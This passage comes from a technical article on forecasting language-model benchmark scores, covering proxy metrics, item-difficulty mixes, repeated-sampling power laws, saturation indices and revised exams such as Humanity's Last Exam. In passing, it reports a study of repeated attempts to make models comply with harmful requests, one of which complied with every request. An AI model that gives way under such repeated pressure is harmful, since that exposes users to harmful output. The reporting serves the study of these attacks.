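They also fitted scaling laws to models of up to about 1 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Switching from accuracy to bits per byte lowered the relative error on 73% of the benchmarks. On MMLU, the error fell from 4.3% to 0.4%, but it rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy quiz questions. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a 1% error in bits per byte is not equivalent to a 1% error in accuracy.

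Picking the better of two datasets is easier than predicting a score, because errors that affect both datasets equally cancel out. *DataDecide* found that none of eight scaling-law methods chose datasets better, for the same compute, than ranking them by their results at one small model size. Such a ranking misses cases where one dataset's curve later crosses another's, but these were evidently too rare to give the fitted curves an advantage.

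### The text the model is scored on

The usefulness of a probability-based score can depend on which text the probability is computed for. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) tracked a model with 1 billion parameters through training. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was noisy and trended in the wrong direction, while its loss on the reference solutions improved smoothly. But on benchmarks whose reference answers look unlike ordinary training text, the loss was at least as noisy as accuracy. Even stock phrases such as "I hope it is correct" made the signal worse.

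rBridge replaces the benchmark's answer with reasoning written by a frontier model and weights the loss on each token by the frontier model's confidence in it, so that a crucial step counts for more than a line break. Using this reasoning cut the average loss by about 75% across five benchmarks, which suggests that the reasoning was much more like the small model's training data. On the *DataDecide* collection, rBridge picked the better dataset 80.8% of the time, averaged over two benchmarks, and needed at least 100 times less compute than the best alternative to reach the same decision accuracy.

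### Eighty measurements of an expert's solution

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, raise two objections to forecasting with task loss, the loss on a benchmark's correct answers. First, it requires a known answer from a closed set, such as the options of a multiple-choice item, but a proof or a program can be written correctly in many ways. Second, even when the answer is known, a lower loss on it may not correspond to better performance.

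Their own data support the second objection. They compared 18 reasoning models on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The models came from six base families and differed in their later training. The rank correlation between accuracy and loss on expert solutions was only 0.27, counting lower loss as better, and the correlation between accuracy and rBridge was 0.33. rBridge had worked well among models that shared a training recipe, so the weak correlations seem to come from comparing models with different recipes.

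Patel and colleagues still use an expert's solution, written by a person or a strong model, but they measure more than its probability. The model under test reads the solution without writing anything itself. At each token t they record ten quantities m_t, including the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, whether that token is in the model's top five, and how uncertain the model is overall. They then average each quantity as

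proxy = Σ w_t·m_t / Σ w_t,

using eight different sets of weights w_t. One set emphasises rare tokens, for example, and another emphasises tokens where the model is uncertain. Ten quantities and eight weightings make 80 proxy metrics, all from one pass over the last 1,000 tokens of each solution.

They tried these metrics on three kinds of forecast, one of which was ranking the 18 models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They fitted a weighted combination of the metrics on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every split. The combination's average rank correlation with true performance was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric, chosen the same way, and 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

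The 0.81 probably overstates how well the method predicts. Each fit used 60% of the models, but the test ranked all 18, so although the benchmarks were new, the fit had already used most of the models. Models that do well on one reasoning benchmark tend to do well on others, so a combination of 80 metrics could partly reflect which models are strong in general, an advantage the loss on web text did not have.

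To study the choice of training data, the researchers used the *DataDecide* models. Their best metric checks whether the expert's token is among the model's top five and gives common tokens more weight. It exceeded 85% decision accuracy with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, while comparing small models on benchmark accuracy took more than a tenth of the target's compute to reach the same level. The researchers picked this metric from 80 after seeing the results, so it could do less well on new datasets.

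The remaining test comes closest to fitting a capability trend. It used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to fit a curve that predicts accuracy from a proxy metric, then compared the predictions with results at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The proxy did better on five benchmarks and worse on the other five. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, its error was 0.3 points and the loss curve's was 9.4, but on ARC Easy its error was 4.9 points and the loss curve's was 0.1.

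A forecast made during training would also need the proxy's future value. In a separate experiment on the harder benchmarks, extrapolating the proxies over a roughly fourfold increase in compute gave an average error of 3% of their range. All of these results come from one model's training run, and it is unknown whether the curves would apply to larger models.

### Tasks without a single correct string

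The proxy method relaxes the need for a known answer, but someone still has to supply a solution. A model that would solve the problem another way may score poorly because its solution differs from the expert's. Suppose an agent (a model that acts in steps) faces 20 choices, each with two equally good actions, and picks between them at random. It always succeeds, but it gives any one recorded solution a probability of 0.5^20, or about one in a million.

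A recorded solution also covers only the situations its author reached. An agent that makes a mistake on step three ends up in a situation that isn't in the recording, and its probabilities on the recorded steps don't measure whether it would recover. Patel and colleagues did not test their metrics on agents, open-ended writing or long documents.

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) had 100 open models assign probabilities to the actions in 500 recorded attempts at ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They then predicted each model's success rate as an agent from the results of the other 99. Predictions based on the average log-probability had a correlation of only 0.20 with the true success rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on the number of parameters alone.

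The pattern of log-probabilities across steps did much better. When Fujikawa and colleagues subtracted each model's average and predicted its success from the models with the most similar patterns, the correlation rose to 0.88. The same ALFWorld patterns were less useful for predicting success in other environments, with a correlation of 0.69 on a test of calling software functions and 0.28 on a set of web tasks, where parameter count gave 0.64. The method also requires the success rates of similar models, which a forecaster does not have when predicting the success of a model stronger than any that exists.

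Another option is to have a model attempt each task many times and use its success rate as the continuous score. Truong and colleagues fit their item response model to such success rates, or to correct-choice probabilities, instead of 0-or-1 grades. Success rates require a reliable grader but no reference solution, and hundreds of attempts per item can be very expensive for long agentic tasks. A model that fails every attempt still scores zero, even if some attempts were nearly correct.

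## How does the mix of easy and hard tasks shape the curve?

The narrow and wide benchmarks described earlier differed only in the spread of item difficulty, but they produced very different curves for the same models. Under the Rasch model, an item adds almost nothing to the slope of the curve when a model's ability is more than about three units above or below the item's difficulty. A benchmark's score therefore rises fastest as ability passes through a difficulty range that contains many items.

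On the narrow benchmark, success rates on all the items rise together, and the score's slope peaks at 25 points per unit of ability. The wide benchmark spreads its items over 12 units, so about a twelfth of them lie in each unit and the score rises by about 8 points per unit. Its curve stays nearly straight because success rates on harder items start to rise as fast as those on easier items level off.

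A third benchmark, also made up, has half its items at difficulty −2 and half at 8. The average difficulty is still 3.

| Ability θ | Narrow (all at 3) | Wide (−3 to 9) | Split (half at −2, half at 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.1% | 3% | 6% |
| −2 | 0.7% | 11% | 25% |
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 44% |
| 2 | 27% | 42% | 49% |
| 4 | 73% | 58% | 51% |
| 6 | 95% | 75% | 56% |
| 8 | 99% | 89% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 97% | 94% |

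The split benchmark's score climbs to 44%, gains only 7 points over the next four units of ability, and then climbs again. A forecaster who had only the first four models' scores could fit a logistic curve with a 50% ceiling that passes within 0.2 points of all four, and would wrongly conclude that the benchmark was almost saturated.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) allows for some of this by giving each benchmark its own slope. Its formula is score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which is larger when the items are similar in difficulty. α is 1 for the narrow benchmark and about one third near the middle of the wide one. No value of α reproduces the plateau on the split benchmark.

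### Gaps in real benchmarks

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and medicine. They used answers from 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters for most benchmarks, and published results from stronger models for agentic tasks. They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, then calculated how far the items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. On 10 of the 25 benchmarks, this average distance was at least 0.1. Progress on these benchmarks will look faster while models are passing through the part of the range where items are crowded together.

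Sun and colleagues also consider a model that improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items. They prove that no statistical test on the benchmark is guaranteed to detect this improvement, however many times the model repeats the items. This is a worst case because it assumes the model doesn't improve at all outside that range. Under the Rasch model, any gain in ability raises the expected score on every item at least slightly, so a gap must be several units wide to produce a plateau like the one in the table.

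BenchFill narrows gaps in difficulty by rewriting existing items into new ones of a chosen difficulty. Adding three items per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The new items could help a developer notice progress inside a gap, but three items in a benchmark of several hundred would barely change the slope of its average score.

Difficulty also matters if models improve more on hard items than a single ability number predicts. *CurveShift* (2026) estimated ability from easy and medium items, held it fixed, and compared performance on hard items before and after reasoning models arrived. Most of the overall trend was a general rise in ability, but the later models gained an extra 0.40 units on hard items, which raises a 10% chance of success to 14% and a 50% chance to 60%. Over that period, a benchmark with more hard items would have shown faster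 progress, even after correcting for its difficulty.

### Many attempts at each item

The effect of the difficulty mix is easiest to calculate when a model can try each item many times. Suppose an item counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, and the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that every attempt fails is

(1 − p)^k,

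which falls exponentially, since each attempt multiplies it by the same factor.

The average over a benchmark can fall much more slowly. If the items' values of p are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

This is close to a power law, because ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth of the failures. Without the items with p below 0.1, the average becomes 0.9^k/(k + 1), which falls exponentially.

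| Attempts k | One item with p = 0.1 | Items with p from 0 to 1 | Items with p from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 9 | 39% | 10% | 4% |
| 99 | 0.003% | 1% | 0.00003% |

Removing the hardest tenth of the items cuts the failure rate at 99 attempts by a factor of more than 30,000, because almost all the failures after that many attempts are on those items. The 1% of items with p below 0.01 account for 63% of these failures.

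The same reasoning works for other distributions. After k attempts, a model has usually solved the items with p well above 1/k and failed those with p well below it, so the failure rate is roughly proportional to the share of items with p below 1/k. If the density of items near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), that share is proportional to k^(−b). The uniform case has b = 1. With b = 0.5, very hard items are more common, and ten times as many attempts reduce failures by only a factor of about 3.

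Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that this tail is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. They wanted to explain a result from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave models up to 10,000 attempts at mathematics and programming problems. The share of problems solved at least once, called coverage, rose smoothly with the number of attempts. Gemma-2B, a small open model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

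Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of coverage often falls as a power law in k. When coverage is high, this quantity nearly equals the failure rate. The fit was good for most tasks and models, but poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proofs.

Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed the results of Pythia, a family of open models, on 128 of these mathematics problems, along with data from another study in which researchers repeatedly tried to make models comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the negative log success rate fell exponentially, as the formula requires. The averages across problems or requests followed a power law, and the distribution of success rates had the necessary tail near zero.

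One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow the pattern. The researchers got it to comply with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no tail of nearly impossible requests. Its curve fell faster than any power law, much as the failure rate in the table does once the hardest items are gone.

This suggests a way to forecast the effect of more attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates on single attempts, then use it to calculate the average success rate within any number of attempts, k. An item that the model never solved in, say, 1,000 attempts still contributes to the fit, because its success rate per attempt is probably between zero and about 1/1,000. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. On real data, they checked only that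 the two methods gave similar exponents when both used all the attempts.

On the wide benchmark, where Rasch difficulties are evenly spread, the share of items solved by a model with ability 0 would rise almost in a straight line against the logarithm of k, the number of attempts. The model would solve 25% of the items in one attempt, 49% in 10, 68% in 100 and 86% in 1,000. This happens because on hard items p, the chance of success per attempt, falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit of difficulty, so making 2.7 times as many attempts helps about as much as one more unit of ability.

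Brown and colleagues saw nearly straight lines of this kind with Llama 3 and Gemma. They also found that models from the same family had similarly shaped curves, shifted sideways, which is expected if extra attempts can substitute for extra ability. Truong and colleagues use the same idea to predict success after many attempts, based on estimates of model ability and question difficulty. They tested it on 12 models and 120 questions, and call the evidence preliminary.

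### When easy and hard questions move in opposite directions

In all these examples, every item gets easier as models improve. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found multiple-choice tasks where some items don't. They tested 56 open models on six tasks with known jumps in performance, including MMLU. They scored each item as −(1 − q_c)², where q_c is the normalised probability of the correct answer, so the best possible score is 0. They then grouped the items by the average score that models below the jump got on each one.

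As training compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, forming a U. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. At compute levels below the jump, the two patterns roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to climb at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started rising for the second time.

Wu and Lo suggest that models initially favor misleading answers on the hard questions. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 18%. They gave 29% to the option that would have been correct without the word "doesn't".

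The way the questions were sorted may also contribute. Suppose small models share an arbitrary preference for option C. They will seem good at questions where C is correct and bad at the others, and scores on the two groups will move apart as the preference strengthens and back together as it fades. This could happen even if the models learned nothing about the subjects. Shuffling the answer options would help distinguish the two explanations.

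Two of Wu and Lo's own checks show that the pattern is not universal. In the first, three tasks without a jump showed no such opposing trends. In the second, the early declines on the arithmetic and Persian tasks disappeared when they used the unnormalised probability of the correct answer. On those two tasks, at least, the decline depends on how models divide probability among the listed options. However, the unnormalised score was less closely related to accuracy.

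Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the jump. It fits a fifth-degree polynomial to the easiest third of the questions and a parabola to the hardest third, averages the two curves, and converts the result to accuracy with a straight-line fit. On MMLU, the method predicted the rise, while a logistic curve fitted directly to accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the logistic forecast looked reasonable but missed the acceleration. Wu and Lo compare the forecasts on plots, without giving error figures.

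These tests are weaker than they look. The researchers located each jump by eye, which required the larger models' scores, and used its location to decide which models to fit. The choice of polynomials also partly determines the result, since a parabola fitted to scores that fall and then flatten out has to turn upward eventually. The forecast can also be sensitive to the cutoff. On MMLU, lowering it from about 3·10^22 to 2·10^22 FLOP made the fifth-degree version fail. Someone using the method before a jump would not know whether the cutoff was late enough.

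### Keeping subtasks with a high signal-to-noise ratio

Another approach is to drop the parts of a benchmark that give unreliable results. Heineman and colleagues did this using the ratio of signal (the spread of scores across models) to noise (the variation between checkpoints). This ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone was closely related to it.

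They ranked the subtasks of MMLU by this ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. Using 16 of the 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the full benchmark. On AutoBencher, a collection of machine-written questions, using six subtasks raised it by 5 points. Because the researchers could see the results for every subset size, these gains are probably close to the best available.

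The ratio can be low because a subject is so hard for the small models that they all score near chance, which weakens the signal. It can also be low because the questions are faulty. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions have errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would put about 7 there, so the ratio is a poor detector of bad labels.

The researchers scored both the small and the large models on the reduced set of 16 subjects, so the 2.6-point gain doesn't show that scores on those subjects better predict which large model will do best on all 57.

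Heineman and colleagues also tried reducing noise without dropping anything, by averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints. With bits per byte as the score, averaging raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average by 2.4 points. It also lowered the scaling-law error on 20 of the 30 tasks. The gain is similar and the forecast still covers the whole benchmark, though averaging requires some extra evaluation.

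### Grouping items by how they scale

A single curve from average loss to average score can fail even when every item scales smoothly. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on one answer and 3 on another. Its chance of producing each answer is e^(−loss), which gives 90% and 5%, an average of 48%. Applying the same formula to the average loss, 1.55, gives only 21%. Average loss becomes a less reliable guide to the average score as the spread of losses widens.

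Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, fit separate curves to groups of similar benchmark items. They trained nine models on the same mix of data and used the eight smaller ones, with 122 million to 12 billion parameters, to predict the scores of the largest, which has 70 billion. Training the largest model took about 27 times as much compute as training the next largest.

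Each small model attempted every item 100 times, which gave each item a list of success rates in order of model size. The researchers discarded the items that no small model ever solved, then grouped items with similar lists, requiring at least ten per group. To each group they fitted

score = g + (1 − g)·e^(−aC^(−b) − c),

where g is the score from guessing and c lowers the ceiling. They kept the groups whose fitted curves rose clearly enough and had a high enough ceiling, and extrapolated those to the large model.

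The last step converts the forecast for the selected items into a forecast for the whole benchmark. The researchers drew a smooth curve relating the two scores, based on the small models and on Qwen2-72B, an open model from another developer. They fixed its ends so that 0% on the selected items means 0% overall and 100% means 100%.

The table gives the errors in percentage points over eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro.

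| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss first, then score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| One curve per benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Grouped items, no conversion step | 2.24 | 5.26 |
| Selected groups, conversion without Qwen2-72B | 2.65 | 4.98 |
| Selected groups, conversion with Qwen2-72B | 1.55 | 2.68 |

Grouping alone reduced the average error from 3.10 to 2.24. Selecting groups and converting their scores lowered the average error further only when the calculation included Qwen2-72B. That model is about as capable as the target, and copying its eight scores would have given an average error of 2.62. The full method clearly improves on copying, but a developer training a model stronger than any existing one would have no similarly capable model to use as a reference.

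The advantage was also smaller when Xu and colleagues reused the same groups to predict the performance of a different kind of model, a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters (here, 32 billion) for each token. The average error was 3.11 points, compared with 3.95 for one curve per benchmark, but the largest error was slightly higher, at 8.11 points compared with 7.86.

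### The items left out

The selected groups contained 94% of the items in MMLU-Pro, 77% in MATH and 53% in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Many of the excluded MATH items were so hard that even the 12-billion-parameter model scored near zero on them.

Suppose we forecast that a larger model will solve 60% of the selected MATH items. Its overall score will be 46% if it solves none of the others and 69% if it solves all of them. The small models' scaling curves cannot narrow that range. Using the conversion curve to narrow it means assuming that scores on the excluded items will rise in step with scores on the selected ones, because they are mostly the same types of question. On MATH, adding Qwen2-72B to the conversion cut the error from 3.99 points to 0.79, so much of the information about the excluded items came from a model that could already solve some of them.

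A forecast based on items chosen for their smooth scaling therefore describes only those items, and extending it to the rest needs separate evidence. How much this matters depends on why the other items were left out. Removing an item with a wrong answer key improves the benchmark, but removing items because no small model has solved them can change the shape of the curve. In the repeated-sampling example, removing a tenth of the items turned a power law into an exponential. Leaving out unsolved items also discards those that matter most for forecasting when models will first be able to do something new.

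## What does saturation do to a fitted trend?

As a benchmark approaches saturation, a trend fitted to its scores flattens even if models keep improving, and the best models become hard to tell apart. In September, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index for this reason.

### The error near a ceiling

If all n items are equally difficult and a model has probability p of solving each one, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This shrinks near 100%, so high scores look very precise. But the score also responds less to ability there. On the logit scale, which measures ability as ln(p/(1 − p)), a small gain in ability raises the score by only p(1 − p) times that gain. Dividing the score's error by this slope gives

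standard error of ability ≈ 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

The table applies the formula to a benchmark of 500 independent items.

| True score | Error of the score, in points | Error of ability | Expected wrong answers | The same, for a model 0.5 units better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 250 | 189 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 0.15 | 50 | 32 |
| 97% | 0.8 | 0.26 | 15 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.45 | 5 | 3 |

In the last row, the better model would tie with or score below the weaker one about 30% of the time. Measuring ability as precisely at 99% as at 50% would take about 12,600 items. A fit that weights each point by its precision should give a score of 99% a twenty-fifth the weight of a score of 50%. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability, not a finite estimate.

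The formula is symmetric, so scores near zero have the same problem. When a model fails few tasks, the uncertainty interval around its time horizon also widens. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete 50% of the time.

When items differ in difficulty, the sum of p(1 − p) over the items replaces n·p(1 − p). With 500 items in each of the benchmarks described earlier, the error in a model's measured ability at ability 10 is about 1.5 on the narrow benchmark and 0.3 on the wide one. The wide benchmark is less precise in the middle of the range, where the error at ability 3 is 0.16, compared with 0.09 on the narrow one.

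### Flawed items lower the ceiling

If 5% of a benchmark's items have a wrong answer key, a model that answers every item correctly will score about 95%. Suppose each model is two units more able than the one before. Scores will still level off near 95%, and a forecaster who assumes that the ceiling is 100% will misread this as slower progress.

| Ability minus item difficulty | Score with 5% flawed items | Ability inferred from a 100% ceiling |
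|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | −0.1 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 93.3% | 2.6 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 95.0% | 2.9 |

Converting scores to the logit scale normally straightens a logistic curve, but here it doesn't, and progress seems to stop even though ability is growing at a constant rate.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found documented problems in 40 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Some of these problems, such as leaks of test questions into training data, raise scores instead of lowering the ceiling. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, had both kinds of problem. The paper cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the relevant code during training.

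Refusals can also lower a model's maximum score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on one hard exam. If testers count these refusals as failures, rather than letting another model answer those questions, Claude Fable 5 cannot score above 91%, however capable it is.

### Early scores do not reveal the ceiling

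One way to estimate the ceiling is to fit it as a parameter, U, in score = U·σ(α + βx), where x is the logarithm of compute. This fails if all the data come from the lower half of the curve. Well below the ceiling, the formula is nearly the exponential U·e^(α + βx), so doubling U and subtracting ln 2 from α gives almost the same curve.

For example, compare σ(x), which has a ceiling of 100%, with 0.7·σ(1.09x + 0.61), which has a ceiling of 70%.

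| x | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 65.9% |

The curves differ by at most 0.2 points over the first four models, and random error in scores on 500 items would be at least three times that. Three models later, the forecasts are 22 points apart.

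A logistic curve starts to slow only when it passes half its ceiling, U. The data therefore begin to constrain U only at about that point, and only if the curve is logistic. A better way to find U is to have experts recheck the items, starting with those that the strongest models keep failing.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. They call it stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark may start to separate models again after an advance such as reasoning models or tool use.

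Their index uses the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, index = e^(−R²),

where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n].

The index is 1 if the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. A value of 0.7 means the best and fifth-best scores are 0.6 standard errors apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or higher.

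The formula uses √n where an ordinary standard error would use n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it means a 500-item benchmark is treated as if it had about 22 items. On MATH-500, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. With n instead of √n, the index would be about 0.14, which counts as low saturation. Even then, the gap between the first and fifth scores would be only 1.4 standard errors, less than the 1.96 usually required to call two scores different.

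Most benchmarks are this sensitive to the settings. Only 18% stayed in the same bin (of five) when n replaced √n, and 48% did when the index used the top three models instead of the top five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing benchmarks, but the count of 29 depends heavily on settings that could easily have been different.

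The index also doesn't measure how far scores are from the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score in place of the ceiling, so any tight cluster of scores counts as close to it. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of questions, got an index of 0.99 although its top scores were about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and some of the other 28 benchmarks may have stagnated too.

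### What goes with saturation

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The saturation index was at least 0.7 for 55% of benchmarks more than five years old and 43% of those released in the past two years. In a regression that included many benchmark properties, age and test size had the most consistent associations with the index.

Larger test sets had lower indices, partly because of how the index is calculated. For the same spread of scores, more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. But more items do help to separate models.

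Many developers keep test questions private so that models cannot train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent it. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the data could hardly have shown a benefit even if there was one. If none of those four had been saturated, chance alone would still produce that result about 6% of the time.

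The comparison of answer formats is stronger. The 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with open answers had similar ages and levels of saturation. Replacing multiple-choice answers with written ones may remove the guessing floor, but it doesn't seem to keep a benchmark useful for longer. Expert-written questions did seem to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which makes the comparison harder.

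### Ceilings set by the task itself

A benchmark can have a ceiling below 100% even if nobody made a mistake in writing it. If a tenth of the items have two equally good answers and the key lists one of them at random, the highest expected score for any model is 95%.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, develops a general theory of such limits. It defines a task's reliability ceiling as

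R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the reference output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the amount of uncertainty that the prompt removes. R* is 1 for arithmetic, where the problem determines the answer. It is much lower for a short story, since a prompt leaves a great deal open. Majumdar proves that a model's output cannot carry a larger share of the information about the reference than R*, whatever the model's size or design.

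The shortfall, 1 − R*, has a resolvable part and a subjective part. Extra context, such as a retrieved document or a clearer specification, can remove the resolvable part, but the subjective part remains because readers legitimately disagree. Both contribute to the loss floor in Majumdar's scaling law. That floor is the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is given, averaged over the training tasks.

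R* is a share of information, not a maximum score, so a forecaster cannot use it as U in the fitted curve. For example, on a yes/no task where both answers are equally common and the prompt points to the keyed answer 90% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 90%, but R* is only 0.53.

Majumdar also proves that when R* is below 1 and graders compare each output with one randomly drawn reference, scores from two evaluation runs cannot correlate perfectly across models. The theorem doesn't give how far the correlation falls below 1, and the gap could be negligible on a large benchmark. The suggested remedy, accepting several reference answers per item, is sensible even if the gap is negligible.

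Majumdar took the code, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks from Akhtar and colleagues' data and added seven writing benchmarks. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Six of the seven writing benchmarks were also highly saturated on the index, but most of the seven had top scores well below the maximum. Two ambiguous question-answering sets, Natural Questions and QuAC, also levelled off well short of 100%.

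The theory predicts this, but stagnation would look the same. Today's models might share a weakness in writing, or the graders might rarely award top marks. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that judges' scores need their own error estimates, but Majumdar applied the accuracy formula throughout. Majumdar acknowledges that the reliability ceiling cannot be observed directly.

### Humanity's Last Exam

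The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because models were scoring close to the maximum on older tests. Epoch AI describes it as 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 8%. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, according to a Neuroscience News article also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

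Some of that rise comes from the tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's score as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked answers wrong if the model appeared to have looked them up there. If a trend starts with scores achieved without tools and ends with scores achieved with them, perhaps 8 points of its rise therefore come from the tools rather than the underlying model.

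HLE is still informative according to the error formula. Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% on 2,500 items gives a standard error of ability of about 0.05, as long as the ceiling is near 100%. If the answer key were wrong for a tenth of the questions, Fable 5.2 would have solved 82% of the rest; with a fifth wrong, that would rise to 93%, and the exam would be nearly saturated. We can't tell from the scores which error rate is closer to the truth.

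### A revised exam starts a new series

The exam's questions have also changed since *Humanity's Last Exam* originally described a set of 3,000. Scale AI says its team later removed questions that were easy to answer by web search and replaced some of them from a backup pool. This probably made the exam harder for models with search tools in particular.

HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's makers, is a larger revision. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with it in its index and reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies one attempt per question and no tools. Plotting the 68% from October and the 74.2% from November on the same line would show a gain of 6 points in two weeks, even though the model, the questions and the access to tools had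 all changed.

Revising a benchmark can change an unchanged model's score in at least three ways. Removing flawed questions raises the highest achievable score, removing easy ones makes the average question harder, and changing the balance of subjects favours some models over others. Half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning and half tests knowledge. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half. Opus 5.5 would score 74% if four fifths of the questions tested reasoning, and 62% if only one fifth did.

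Removing easy questions can change a benchmark's scores substantially. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis now uses only 40, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40, which would be 84% on the full set if it also solves the other 30. The shorter test compares the strongest models almost as well, since the removed questions no longer separated them, but it is worse for comparing weaker models, and its scores can't extend the series from the full set.

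It is safest to fit a separate trend to each version of a benchmark, unless the same models have taken both. Artificial Analysis had scores from the same models on two versions of AA-Omniscience, its own knowledge benchmark, and found that they averaged 2 points lower on the new version. Putting old and new benchmarks on a common scale also starts with models that have taken both.

### Slower scores or slower progress?

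On the logit scale, the rise from 8% to 74.2% on HLE is 3.5 units in just under two years, or about 2 units a year. Two data points, with a change in tools between them, are a poor basis for a forecast, but they can illustrate what steady progress would look like from here. If the ceiling is 100% and ability keeps growing at that rate, the score will reach about 95% after one more year and 99% after two. The annual gain falls from 21 points to 4, or from 14 to 2 if the ceiling is 90%, even though capability grows at the same rate throughout.

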